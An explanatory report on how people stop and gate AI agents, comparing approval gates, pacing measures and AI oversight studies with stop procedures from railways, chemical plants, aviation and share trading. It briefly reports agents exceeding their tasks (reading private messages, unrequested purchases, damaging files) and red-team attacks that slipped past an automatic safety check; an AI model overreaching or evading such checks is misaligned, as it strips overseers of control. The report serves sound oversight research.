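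The choice should depend on whether anyone can undo the action, how much harm it could do, how rare it is, and how much harm a delay would do. For payments, the company can calculate whether human approval is worth having. It is when *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the payment is wrong, *r* the chance that the reviewer notices, *H* the unrecoverable loss, and *C* the cost of the review and the delay. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the manager catches eight wrong payments in ten, money paid wrongly can't be recovered, and each review costs £4. Reviewing a £900 payment then saves 72p on average, which is less than the review costs. The break-even point is a £5,000 payment, so on these made-up figures the £10,000 limit is too high.

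The sum is less helpful for rare disasters, because nobody has a good estimate of *p*.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Possible harm | How often | Cost of delay | Sensible control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Nothing to undo | Small | Hundreds a day | High in total | Narrow access and a log |
| Pay £900 against a matching order | Sometimes | Small | Dozens a day | Moderate in total | Automatic checks and a daily limit |
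| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, but not payments already sent | Large | A few a month | Low | One approver, who phones the supplier |
| Delete the payment records | Only from a backup | Large | Almost never | Low | Two approvers |
| Cut a hacked laptop off the network | Yes, within minutes | Small | Rare | Very high | Act at once, with an override |

Surapani and colleagues would require fresh human approval for certain types of action: messages to outsiders, changes to permissions, payments, deletions and releases of new software. That is a reasonable starting point for a general assistant, but it would send every £900 invoice to the manager, which the company bought the agent to avoid. An agent whose whole job is a risky type of action needs finer limits within that type.

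### Gates on training, internal use and release

AI companies can place gates on much larger steps, such as starting a training run, using a new model in their own research or releasing it to the public. These steps suit a gate because they are far rarer than payments, the possible harm is greater and nobody can recall published weights. But a company that delays can lose ground when competitors are close behind. And if the gate is voluntary, the company that wants to go ahead also sets the rule, gives the approval and controls the enforcement point.

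Anthropic announced two such gates on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects a full stop to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants to slow it enough to steer safely. The company delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main purpose was to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay. In *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, Faisal (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. That is a restart condition, though the company itself judges whether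 it has met it. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real or just a natural gap between training runs.

The other measure limits internal use. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making later models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this an experiment and a "first small step" towards a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

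The 14-day wait is a timer rather than an authorisation chokepoint, because the model becomes available for this research on the fifteenth day without anyone's approval. The law that Amodei proposes would also set a timer, of 60 to 90 days, which would end on schedule unless a government agency lengthened it. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases, training runs and internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk, but officials would again have to act in time. A compulsory licence would reverse the default by requiring approval before a developer could proceed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power to block but expects judgements to be disputed, because nobody can yet measure these risks well. A decision on a release depends on a forecast of what the model might do, which is harder to check than whether a £14,200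 payment exceeds a £10,000 limit.

These measures appear to gain little time. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, estimates from its model that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this is slightly too low. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate how waiting periods affect when superintelligence arrives. For comparison, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a 15% cap on the share of computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable.

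| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
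| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | A runaway acceleration of AI progress | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The two sets of figures for waiting periods look consistent, but both come from one group's model, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is wide. The explanation for the small effects is more convincing than any single number. During the pretraining delay, Anthropic's other research continues. During a waiting period, as Gould and Bostock point out, researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Amodei had hoped in an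 earlier essay that pacing might provide "an extra year or two", but neither length of waiting period provides close to that much time.

Häggström finds the 14-day wait almost indescribably inadequate and wants development to stop. Lifland is less critical, calling the wait's effect "non-negligible" if the company keeps to it throughout, and sees value in practising the technique. Days of delay also don't fully measure the value of the pretraining pause, because its stated purpose was to make the next model safer and harder to steal. If six weeks of work achieve that, the pause was useful even if it delays dangerous capabilities by only two days.

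OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a gate that would open based on evidence rather than on a set date. Developers would agree not to train past a certain level of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a specified milestone. Lower perplexity generally means a more capable model, so the gate would have a measurable threshold. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture advances made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the limit. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text worse but could still be extremely capable. Larsen and colleagues would still accept a perplexity limit as one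 rule among several, and consider it harder to game than a company's own written argument that its model is safe.

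## What do older industries teach about stopping machines safely?

AI companies are still trying out their first gates and stop procedures. Operators of escalators, chemical plants, railways, airlines and automated share trading have had much longer to work out theirs, and many of their rules were introduced after specific accidents.

### Anyone may press the button

The stop button at the foot of an escalator is one of the simplest overrides. The danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and stopping usually makes riders safer, but people still fail to use it. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. According to Perez, riders walked past on the adjacent stairs, and two pulled at him briefly before moving on. Nobody pressed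 the marked button until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) puts the wait for staff at more than 22 minutes, and McCluskey died ten days later.

The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders that they could stop an escalator themselves. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that this time another rider pressed the stop button, and the woman escaped with a hand injury. Perez puts the response time at about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, but a single rescue can't prove it, and the rescuer was just in front of the woman when she fell.

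Advertising the stop button is risky because some people press it for fun, and a sudden halt can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority kept quiet about its escalator buttons for that reason, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. One English train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. That delay seems tolerable for an alarm that people know how to use. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note where the buttons are before they step on.

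A company that gives its staff a halt button for an AI agent should expect the same hesitation. A clerk who notices a duplicate payment may assume that someone senior is dealing with it, unless the company has told every clerk that pressing the button is their job too. But passers-by can't see most AI faults, and an online button open to everyone would let a rival or a vandal shut down an honest business. Open access suits AI that controls a machine in a room. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent overheats an oven while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system, who could stop it with a plain switch on the wall.

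### Stopping in the right order

People can stop an escalator safely without understanding how it works, but a chemical plant is harder to stop because it holds material under heat and pressure, sometimes in the middle of a reaction. If someone cuts the power or closes a valve at the wrong moment, the reaction can run out of control or toxic gas can escape. Engineers therefore plan a sequenced shutdown, a fixed order of steps that brings the plant to a safe state. Machinery standards similarly distinguish between a stop that cuts the power immediately and one that first brings the machine to rest under control.

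Several layers of protection back up the sequence. Operators respond to alarms first. If they fail to, an automatic system of sensors, logic and valves shuts the plant down once a reading crosses a set threshold. Relief valves and physical containment come last. Engineers commonly design the automatic layer so that losing power or a signal moves the plant towards its safe state.

Any of these layers can fail. In November 2014, operators at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, blamed high-pressure alarms on a familiar problem with water in the pipes, and a release of methyl mercaptan killed four workers. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found Triton, malware designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

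The person who sees the danger may also lack the authority or the knowledge to stop the plant. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge order one. An AI company could split the roles the same way, but this helps only if the operator is awake and answers quickly.

The order of steps matters for software too. Suppose the invoice agent has sixty payments waiting at the bank. If the company revokes the bank credential first, the agent can make no new payments, but the company's own software may no longer be able to cancel the sixty. The company would do better to refuse new requests, cancel the queue, record which bills the agent has paid, and then revoke the credential. If a thief has taken over the agent, though, the company should cut access at once and telephone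 the bank, because delay gives the thief more time.

Plant engineers know what is in each vessel and can write the shutdown sequence years in advance, with a pressure reading to trigger it. An AI agent that chooses its own tools may be halfway through a job that nobody foresaw. Its operator needs an up-to-date list of everything the agent has started but not finished, because a fixed checklist will miss some of it. "Unusual behaviour" is also a much vaguer trigger than a pressure reading.

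### Telling everyone else

Stopping a train may protect its passengers but endanger those on the train behind. Perez found that in 1898 London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stranded train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail along the way. A driver who set one off had to stop, then proceed with caution, and had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. The same default applies at an authorisation chokepoint, where a request that gets no answer is not authorised.

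As trains became faster, they needed more room to brake, and guards could not walk far enough in time. Crews now warn the signaller by radio or telephone, or clip a wire across the rails. The wire makes the signalling system register that stretch of track as occupied, so the signals protecting it turn to danger without anyone having to decide.

The passenger alarm has developed in a similar direction. On current British trains, it applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely. That is sensible, but it can look to passengers as if nothing has happened. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out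 of the ends of the carriages onto the track. Ten years later, at Clapham Common, around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves out of a train that was partly in a tunnel. The alarms worked on both occasions, but nobody told the passengers that staff had received them.

Companies that link several agents face both problems. Suppose a second agent plans spending from the bills the invoice agent reports. If the clerk halts the invoice agent and the second agent takes the silence to mean no bills are due, it may spend the money elsewhere. Under the 1898 rule, it would stop and ask. The halt button should also confirm that it has worked, because a clerk who presses it and sees no change may do something rash, such as unplugging the server.

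The comparison with railways fails when the AI agents belong to strangers. Railway signallers and controllers can find a train and hold the others back, and a train can't leave the track. Nobody has a similar way to locate AI agents, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### Keeping a stopped machine stopped

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil at Nantes, Quebec, on a slope just over seven miles uphill from the town of Lac-Mégantic. As Perez recounts, the engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. With the locomotive off, the air pressure leaked away, and just before one in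 the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The firefighters solved the immediate problem without knowing that the loss of power would release the train. In a typical chemical plant, a loss of power moves the process towards safety instead.

Canada's transport department responded with rules for stopped trains. Railways had to keep unauthorised people out of unattended cabs and remove the reverser, the handle that sets a locomotive's direction. They could no longer leave a locomotive unattended on a main track if it was coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods. The US railway regulator issued a similar emergency order.

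A software stop can be undone by accident in much the same way. Suppose the clerk pauses the invoice agent with a setting that exists only in the server's memory. That night, a technician who has never heard of the agent restarts the server to install an update. The restart erases the setting, and the agent goes back to paying bills. To keep the agent stopped, the company would have to revoke its credential, turn off any automatic restart, and let only named people switch it on again.

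A railway can calculate how many hand brakes a train needs on a particular slope, but there is no equivalent calculation for securing an AI system. An AI system may also have copies elsewhere, so securing a dangerous model includes guarding its weights against theft.

### From grounding to return

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is an example of regulators stopping a machine completely. Crashes in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopia on 10 March 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the European regulator followed the next day. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acted on 13 March, the last of the world's main aviation regulators to do so. By then, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019), airlines and regulators from dozens of countries had grounded their fleets. The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737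 MAX* (2019) notes that the day before the FAA acted, its acting head had announced that the agency had no basis for a grounding.

Whether the FAA was careful or slow is still open to argument. Airlinerwatch (2023), summarising a report by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, writes that FAA engineers had suggested grounding the 737 Max. One engineer's draft analysis put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard, but it was unfinished because detailed flight data was missing. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* is more favourable to the FAA and reports that officials were waiting for better data and did not overrule their staff. Both accounts can be true. No third aircraft crashed during the wait, but officials could not have known that none would, and a rough estimate of 13 times the acceptable risk seems reason enough to stop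 flying until better data arrives. The FAA's guidance on assessing risk after an accident was also a decade old.

The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), is a useful template. It took effect immediately, before anyone had established the cause. The FAA cited information from the wreckage and satellite tracking that suggested similarities between the crashes. Aircraft in the air could complete their soonest planned landing but could not take off again. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers for storage, repair or testing. An airline that disobeyed could lose its certificate, and anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a court to review the order. The order remained in force until the FAA lifted or changed it.

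Lifting the grounding took twenty months. Perez describes the fault as a design problem involving flight software called MCAS and its interaction with a sensor, the pilots and the certification process, so replacing a broken part would not have fixed it. In August 2020, the FAA's *14 CFR Part 39* (2020) proposed repairs including new flight-control software, new crew procedures and rerouted wiring, followed by a sensor test and a readiness flight. After considering public comments, the FAA made its directive final on 18 November and lifted the grounding. Before the aircraft could return to service, the FAA still had to approve each US airline's revised pilot training, and airlines had to carry out maintenance on parked aircraft. The return depended on these repairs and checks and did not have to wait for the accident investigations to end.

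The US Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. This is an example of the regulatory capture that critics fear in any specialist regulator.

A stop order for an AI model could borrow most of the features of the FAA's order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX. It could take effect at once, let critical tasks reach a safe stopping point, allow researchers to test the model, and state the conditions for restarting it. Proving that the model was fixed would be harder. Investigators traced the MAX's problem to a particular system, and the FAA could require the same corrections on every aircraft. But an AI model may misbehave only in response to certain requests, and retraining it to stop one kind of misbehaviour can leave others undiscovered. Competition would also create pressure to shorten the halt.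 Open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, so a twenty-month halt to a single model would end long after similar abilities had become available elsewhere.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The nearest precedent in software comes from share trading, where programs have for years sent orders faster than people can read them. The clearest failure was at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US share-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the failure in detail.

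In July 2012 Knight installed new code on its order-routing system, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still had an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. The old function had counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

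Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, and the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. Knight had no procedure telling its engineers when to disconnect from the market, so they looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there as well. They should have disconnected before trying to diagnose the problem.

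The SEC had adopted its market access rule in 2010 to prevent such failures. The rule requires brokers to block mistaken orders and orders beyond preset financial limits before they reach the market. Brokers must also review their controls every year, keep a written description that officials can inspect, and have their chief executive certify compliance. Knight's description was incomplete, and its reviews never considered that the order router might malfunction. Its chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" for complying. After the losses, the SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement case under the rule and required Knight to hire an independent consultant.

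The EU's rule is more explicit about stopping. Since January 2018, the European Commission's *General Organisational Requirements* (2016), part of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, has required trading firms to have a "kill functionality".

| | US market access rule | EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 |
|---|---|---|
| Before an order goes out | Block mistaken or duplicate orders and those beyond credit or capital limits | Limit the price, value, volume and number of orders |
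| Emergency stop | Controls and procedures suited to the risk; the SEC faulted Knight for having no guidance on disconnecting | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately; be able to shut down without disorder in the market |
| Runaway repetition | Block orders that appear to be duplicates | Switch off automatically after a set number of repeats, until a designated employee switches it on again |
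| Monitoring | Regular review of whether the controls work | Real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds |
| Checking | Annual review, chief executive's certificate, records for officials | Annual self-assessment, internal audit where the firm has one, and tests at twice the peak volume of the past six months |

The kill functionality would not have saved Knight by itself, because it cancels only unfilled orders, and Knight's losses came from completed trades. The limit on repetition would have been far more useful. Knight averaged about 1,500 trades a second, so a limit of 10,000 would have stopped the system within seven seconds. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2017) says the kill functionality does not have to be a single button, provided the firm can pull all its orders immediately.

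EU law also requires a second way to stop trading, from outside the firm. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, a companion rule in the handbook of the FCA, the UK financial regulator, requires exchanges to have arrangements for suspending a member's access and cancelling orders. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach a trading firm's monitoring staff at any time, and the firm must test those contacts, including outside trading hours. Hugging Face had no equivalent contact to call in July 2026.

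Much of this would work well for AI agents. The invoice agent that pays the same £900 bill every four minutes has essentially the same fault as Knight's system, at a slower speed, and a rule that switched it off after the second identical payment would limit the loss to £1,800. If an employee had to switch it back on, they would have a reason to find the cause first. The checks are less worth copying, because both rules rely heavily on firms assessing themselves, and an annual review gives little idea of how often a stop would fail when needed.

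Trading is also unusually easy to limit, because every order has a price and a quantity, and orders sent to an exchange pass through a system that can refuse them. A general-purpose agent may send emails, edit software and move money within the same hour. Nobody can add those actions into a single total and cap it, so the mail server, the code repository and the bank would each need their own limits.

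## Do people use overrides and approvals well?

Most stops and gates depend at some point on someone noticing a problem, judging it and acting. Knight Capital's staff acted on none of the 97 emails that mentioned the fault, and riders at Davis station walked past a marked stop button. Studies from 2026 suggest that people supervising AI agents often do no better. Much of the evidence on agents comes from programmers, who started using them early.

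### How often people say yes

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone proves little about how carefully users review them, because most requests are harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

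Planting a bad request is a better test. A research firm working for Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers coding work without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An AI classifier that reviews each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

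The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on an employer's database. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the automatic check the default. But developers describe similar habits in their own work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same. Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

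Developers who knew about the risks were no more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy use might otherwise have explained it, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests without close review.

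People outside software also approve things they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those seven. Others first wrote rules for whether the assistant could take each kind of action freely, had to ask first or could never take it. They mostly chose "ask", and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since many people would be happy for an assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight. But 74% of the rule-writers who were asked let it read private messages, which is harder to explain.

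Careless approval also contributes to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The figures don't show how often users prevented damage, because nobody files a report when a review works.

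Some of the clicking through approvals reflects a change in how people supervise AI more than neglect. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they are relying on overrides instead of approving actions in advance.

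### The arithmetic of approval

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue", and the number of requests explains much of it. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a gate holds 2% of them for a person to review. At three minutes each, those 200 reviews take 10 staff hours. If the gate holds 20%, the reviews take 100 hours. If the company hires no more reviewers, they have only 18 seconds per request.

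| Share of actions held | Requests a day | Staff hours at three minutes each | Time per request with 10 staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 10 | 3 minutes |
| 5% | 500 | 25 | 72 seconds |
| 10% | 1,000 | 50 | 36 seconds |
| 20% | 2,000 | 100 | 18 seconds |

An approver can read a supplier's name and an amount in 18 seconds, but doesn't have time to find the invoice and compare the account number. Requiring approval for more requests can therefore make the process less safe, because the dangerous requests get the same 18 seconds as the harmless ones.

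Poor attention also changes which payments are worth reviewing. The earlier calculation for the invoice agent assumed that the manager caught eight in ten wrong payments, which made a £4 review worthwhile for payments above £5,000. If the manager did only as well as Anthropic's testers, the break-even point would rise to about £29,400.

### Too much trust, and too little

More time would not solve everything, because people often do not realise they need it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic tests did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions, yet the programmers fixed just 28 of 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of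 five, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would have caught few mistakes. Time spent was a better sign, as programmers averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed the fault and 5.8 when they missed it.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task in which the tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

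Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it, long predates AI agents. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin describes an experiment in which people followed a robot through a simulated fire. Although they had already seen the robot malfunction, every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe route.

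The figures from medicine look milder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made 560 assessments with AI advice. Wrong advice made them abandon a correct judgement in 38 cases, about 7%, and right advice corrected a mistake in 29. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the errors larger. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations. However, both figures are percentages of all cases, including the many in which the AI was right, so they understate how often doctors accept wrong advice. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* had also made their own estimates before they saw the AI's, which a manager approving an agent's request usually has not done.

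People can also ignore a machine that is right. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which doctors who could consult GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 performed strongly by itself. The doctors may have rejected good advice or not known how to get it. In a later trial on patient care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. Unwarranted distrust also leads people to trigger overrides when nothing is wrong. Teaching reviewers to be more suspicious would only replace some errors with others unless they can also tell good output from bad. Explanations don't reliably give them that ability. In another trial that *AI Consilium* describes, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

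### Long watches and lost practice

Using an override well often requires watching a system for hours while nothing goes wrong. People get worse at spotting faults the longer they watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Htin gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021. The system that controls engine thrust malfunctioned, and the pilots did not check the engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disconnected, they could not recover the aircraft.

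People who supervise automated systems also get less practice. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the "ironies of automation". People are left to deal with the machine's failures, but the machine has taken over the routine work that prepared them to do so. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said, "my coding skills are getting rusty". *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which students with coding agents did better on their first tasks but understood the code less well. That is evidence of weaker learning, not of experts losing a skill, and few studies have directly measured skill loss among people who supervise agents.

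Lost skill also makes an override more disruptive. If nobody in the accounts office remembers how to match invoices to orders by hand, suppliers go unpaid while the agent is halted, so the clerk has good reason to hesitate before halting it.

### A rule that pilots rarely follow

Airline pilots have clear rules and thorough training, but they rarely abandon a landing when policy requires it. An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high close to the runway. Airline policy then requires a go-around, in which the crew stops the landing, climbs and tries again. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that crews do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) puts unstable approaches at 4% of all approaches.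 In 10,000 approaches, about 400 would be unstable, and crews would go around in about 12 of those.

The project surveyed 2,340 pilots and 128 airline managers to find out why. Pilots did not consider the criteria realistic, and managers paid little attention to whether crews followed them. Crews also know that go-arounds can be dangerous, and they reported that one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome. Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent about half of all accidents, though they call the underlying studies somewhat subjective. They also accept that existing guidance may require go-arounds when the risk is very low.

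The 3% doesn't predict how often people would override an AI system, because these pilots were deciding whether to abandon their own landing, not whether to overrule a machine. But it shows that trained professionals will widely disregard a stopping rule when they think its threshold is wrong and nobody follows up. If an AI company's rule halts too many harmless tasks, its staff will probably start ignoring the rule.

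### Laws that assume a capable human

Many laws nevertheless rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act does. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies. Twenty-three were proposed or enacted laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned two controversial risk-scoring tools, one for criminal justice and one for child welfare. Some restrict only decisions made entirely by computer, while Washington State's facial recognition law requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions.

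Green found two flaws in the policies. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. The policies still give the impression of protection, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. Green compared the policies with existing experiments and did not test them in use. The review concerns people judging individual decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, so it applies more directly to approval gates than to emergency stops.

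When such a safeguard fails, people tend to blame the person nearest the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Htin applies the idea to the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver was partly to blame, but Uber had designed a job that consisted of watching a mostly reliable machine, which people do badly. A manager with 18 seconds per request is in a similar position, because their name will be on the approval if a payment turns out to be fraudulent.

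### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Legal scholars want organisations to state what the human is for. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price have listed roles, some of which Htin adapts. A person in a "resilience" role takes over when the system meets a case it cannot handle. A person in a "friction" role slows the decision down, as when a judge has to write down reasons before seeing a computer's risk score. Htin contrasts these roles with a "warm body", an operator who is present but has no influence over the outcome. Stating the role makes it easier to see whether someone has the time, information and authority to perform it, and to judge fairly who was at fault. None of these studies tests whether stating the role helps people catch more errors. Green would go further by requiring government agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works and then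 obtain public approval before using an algorithm.

The evidence for requiring approval of fewer actions is mixed. The decline among Anthropic's testers after 50 requests supports it. So does the finding that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual requests, although people may reject a plan because they would do the job differently. In Yan's experiment, having a model approve some actions itself cut the number of approval requests from 18 to 10, but participants in that group blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% among those who decided on everything.

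The content of approval requests may matter as much as their number. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected code changes line by line were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny, though careful developers may simply be more likely to check both code and risky actions. Salerno and colleagues conclude from 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners that software should make clear whether an action is reversible. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired.

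The strongest quantitative evidence is for letting an automatic check halt the action first. In Anthropic's experiment, the check blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed. Adding the testers' refusals to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. But in a separate exercise, the safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to get past the check, and it still missed 7% of them after improvements. Blajev and Curtis likewise think automatic alerts could be the most effective single remedy for pilots, but they did not test them.

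The handover to a person remains a weak point. Yan's model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Claude Code returns to manual approval after its check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. That gives the decision back to a possibly tired user just when something unusual may be happening. For the worst actions, requiring more than a simple "yes" is safer. Anthropic's check never approves sending a user's secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must switch modes or run the command personally.

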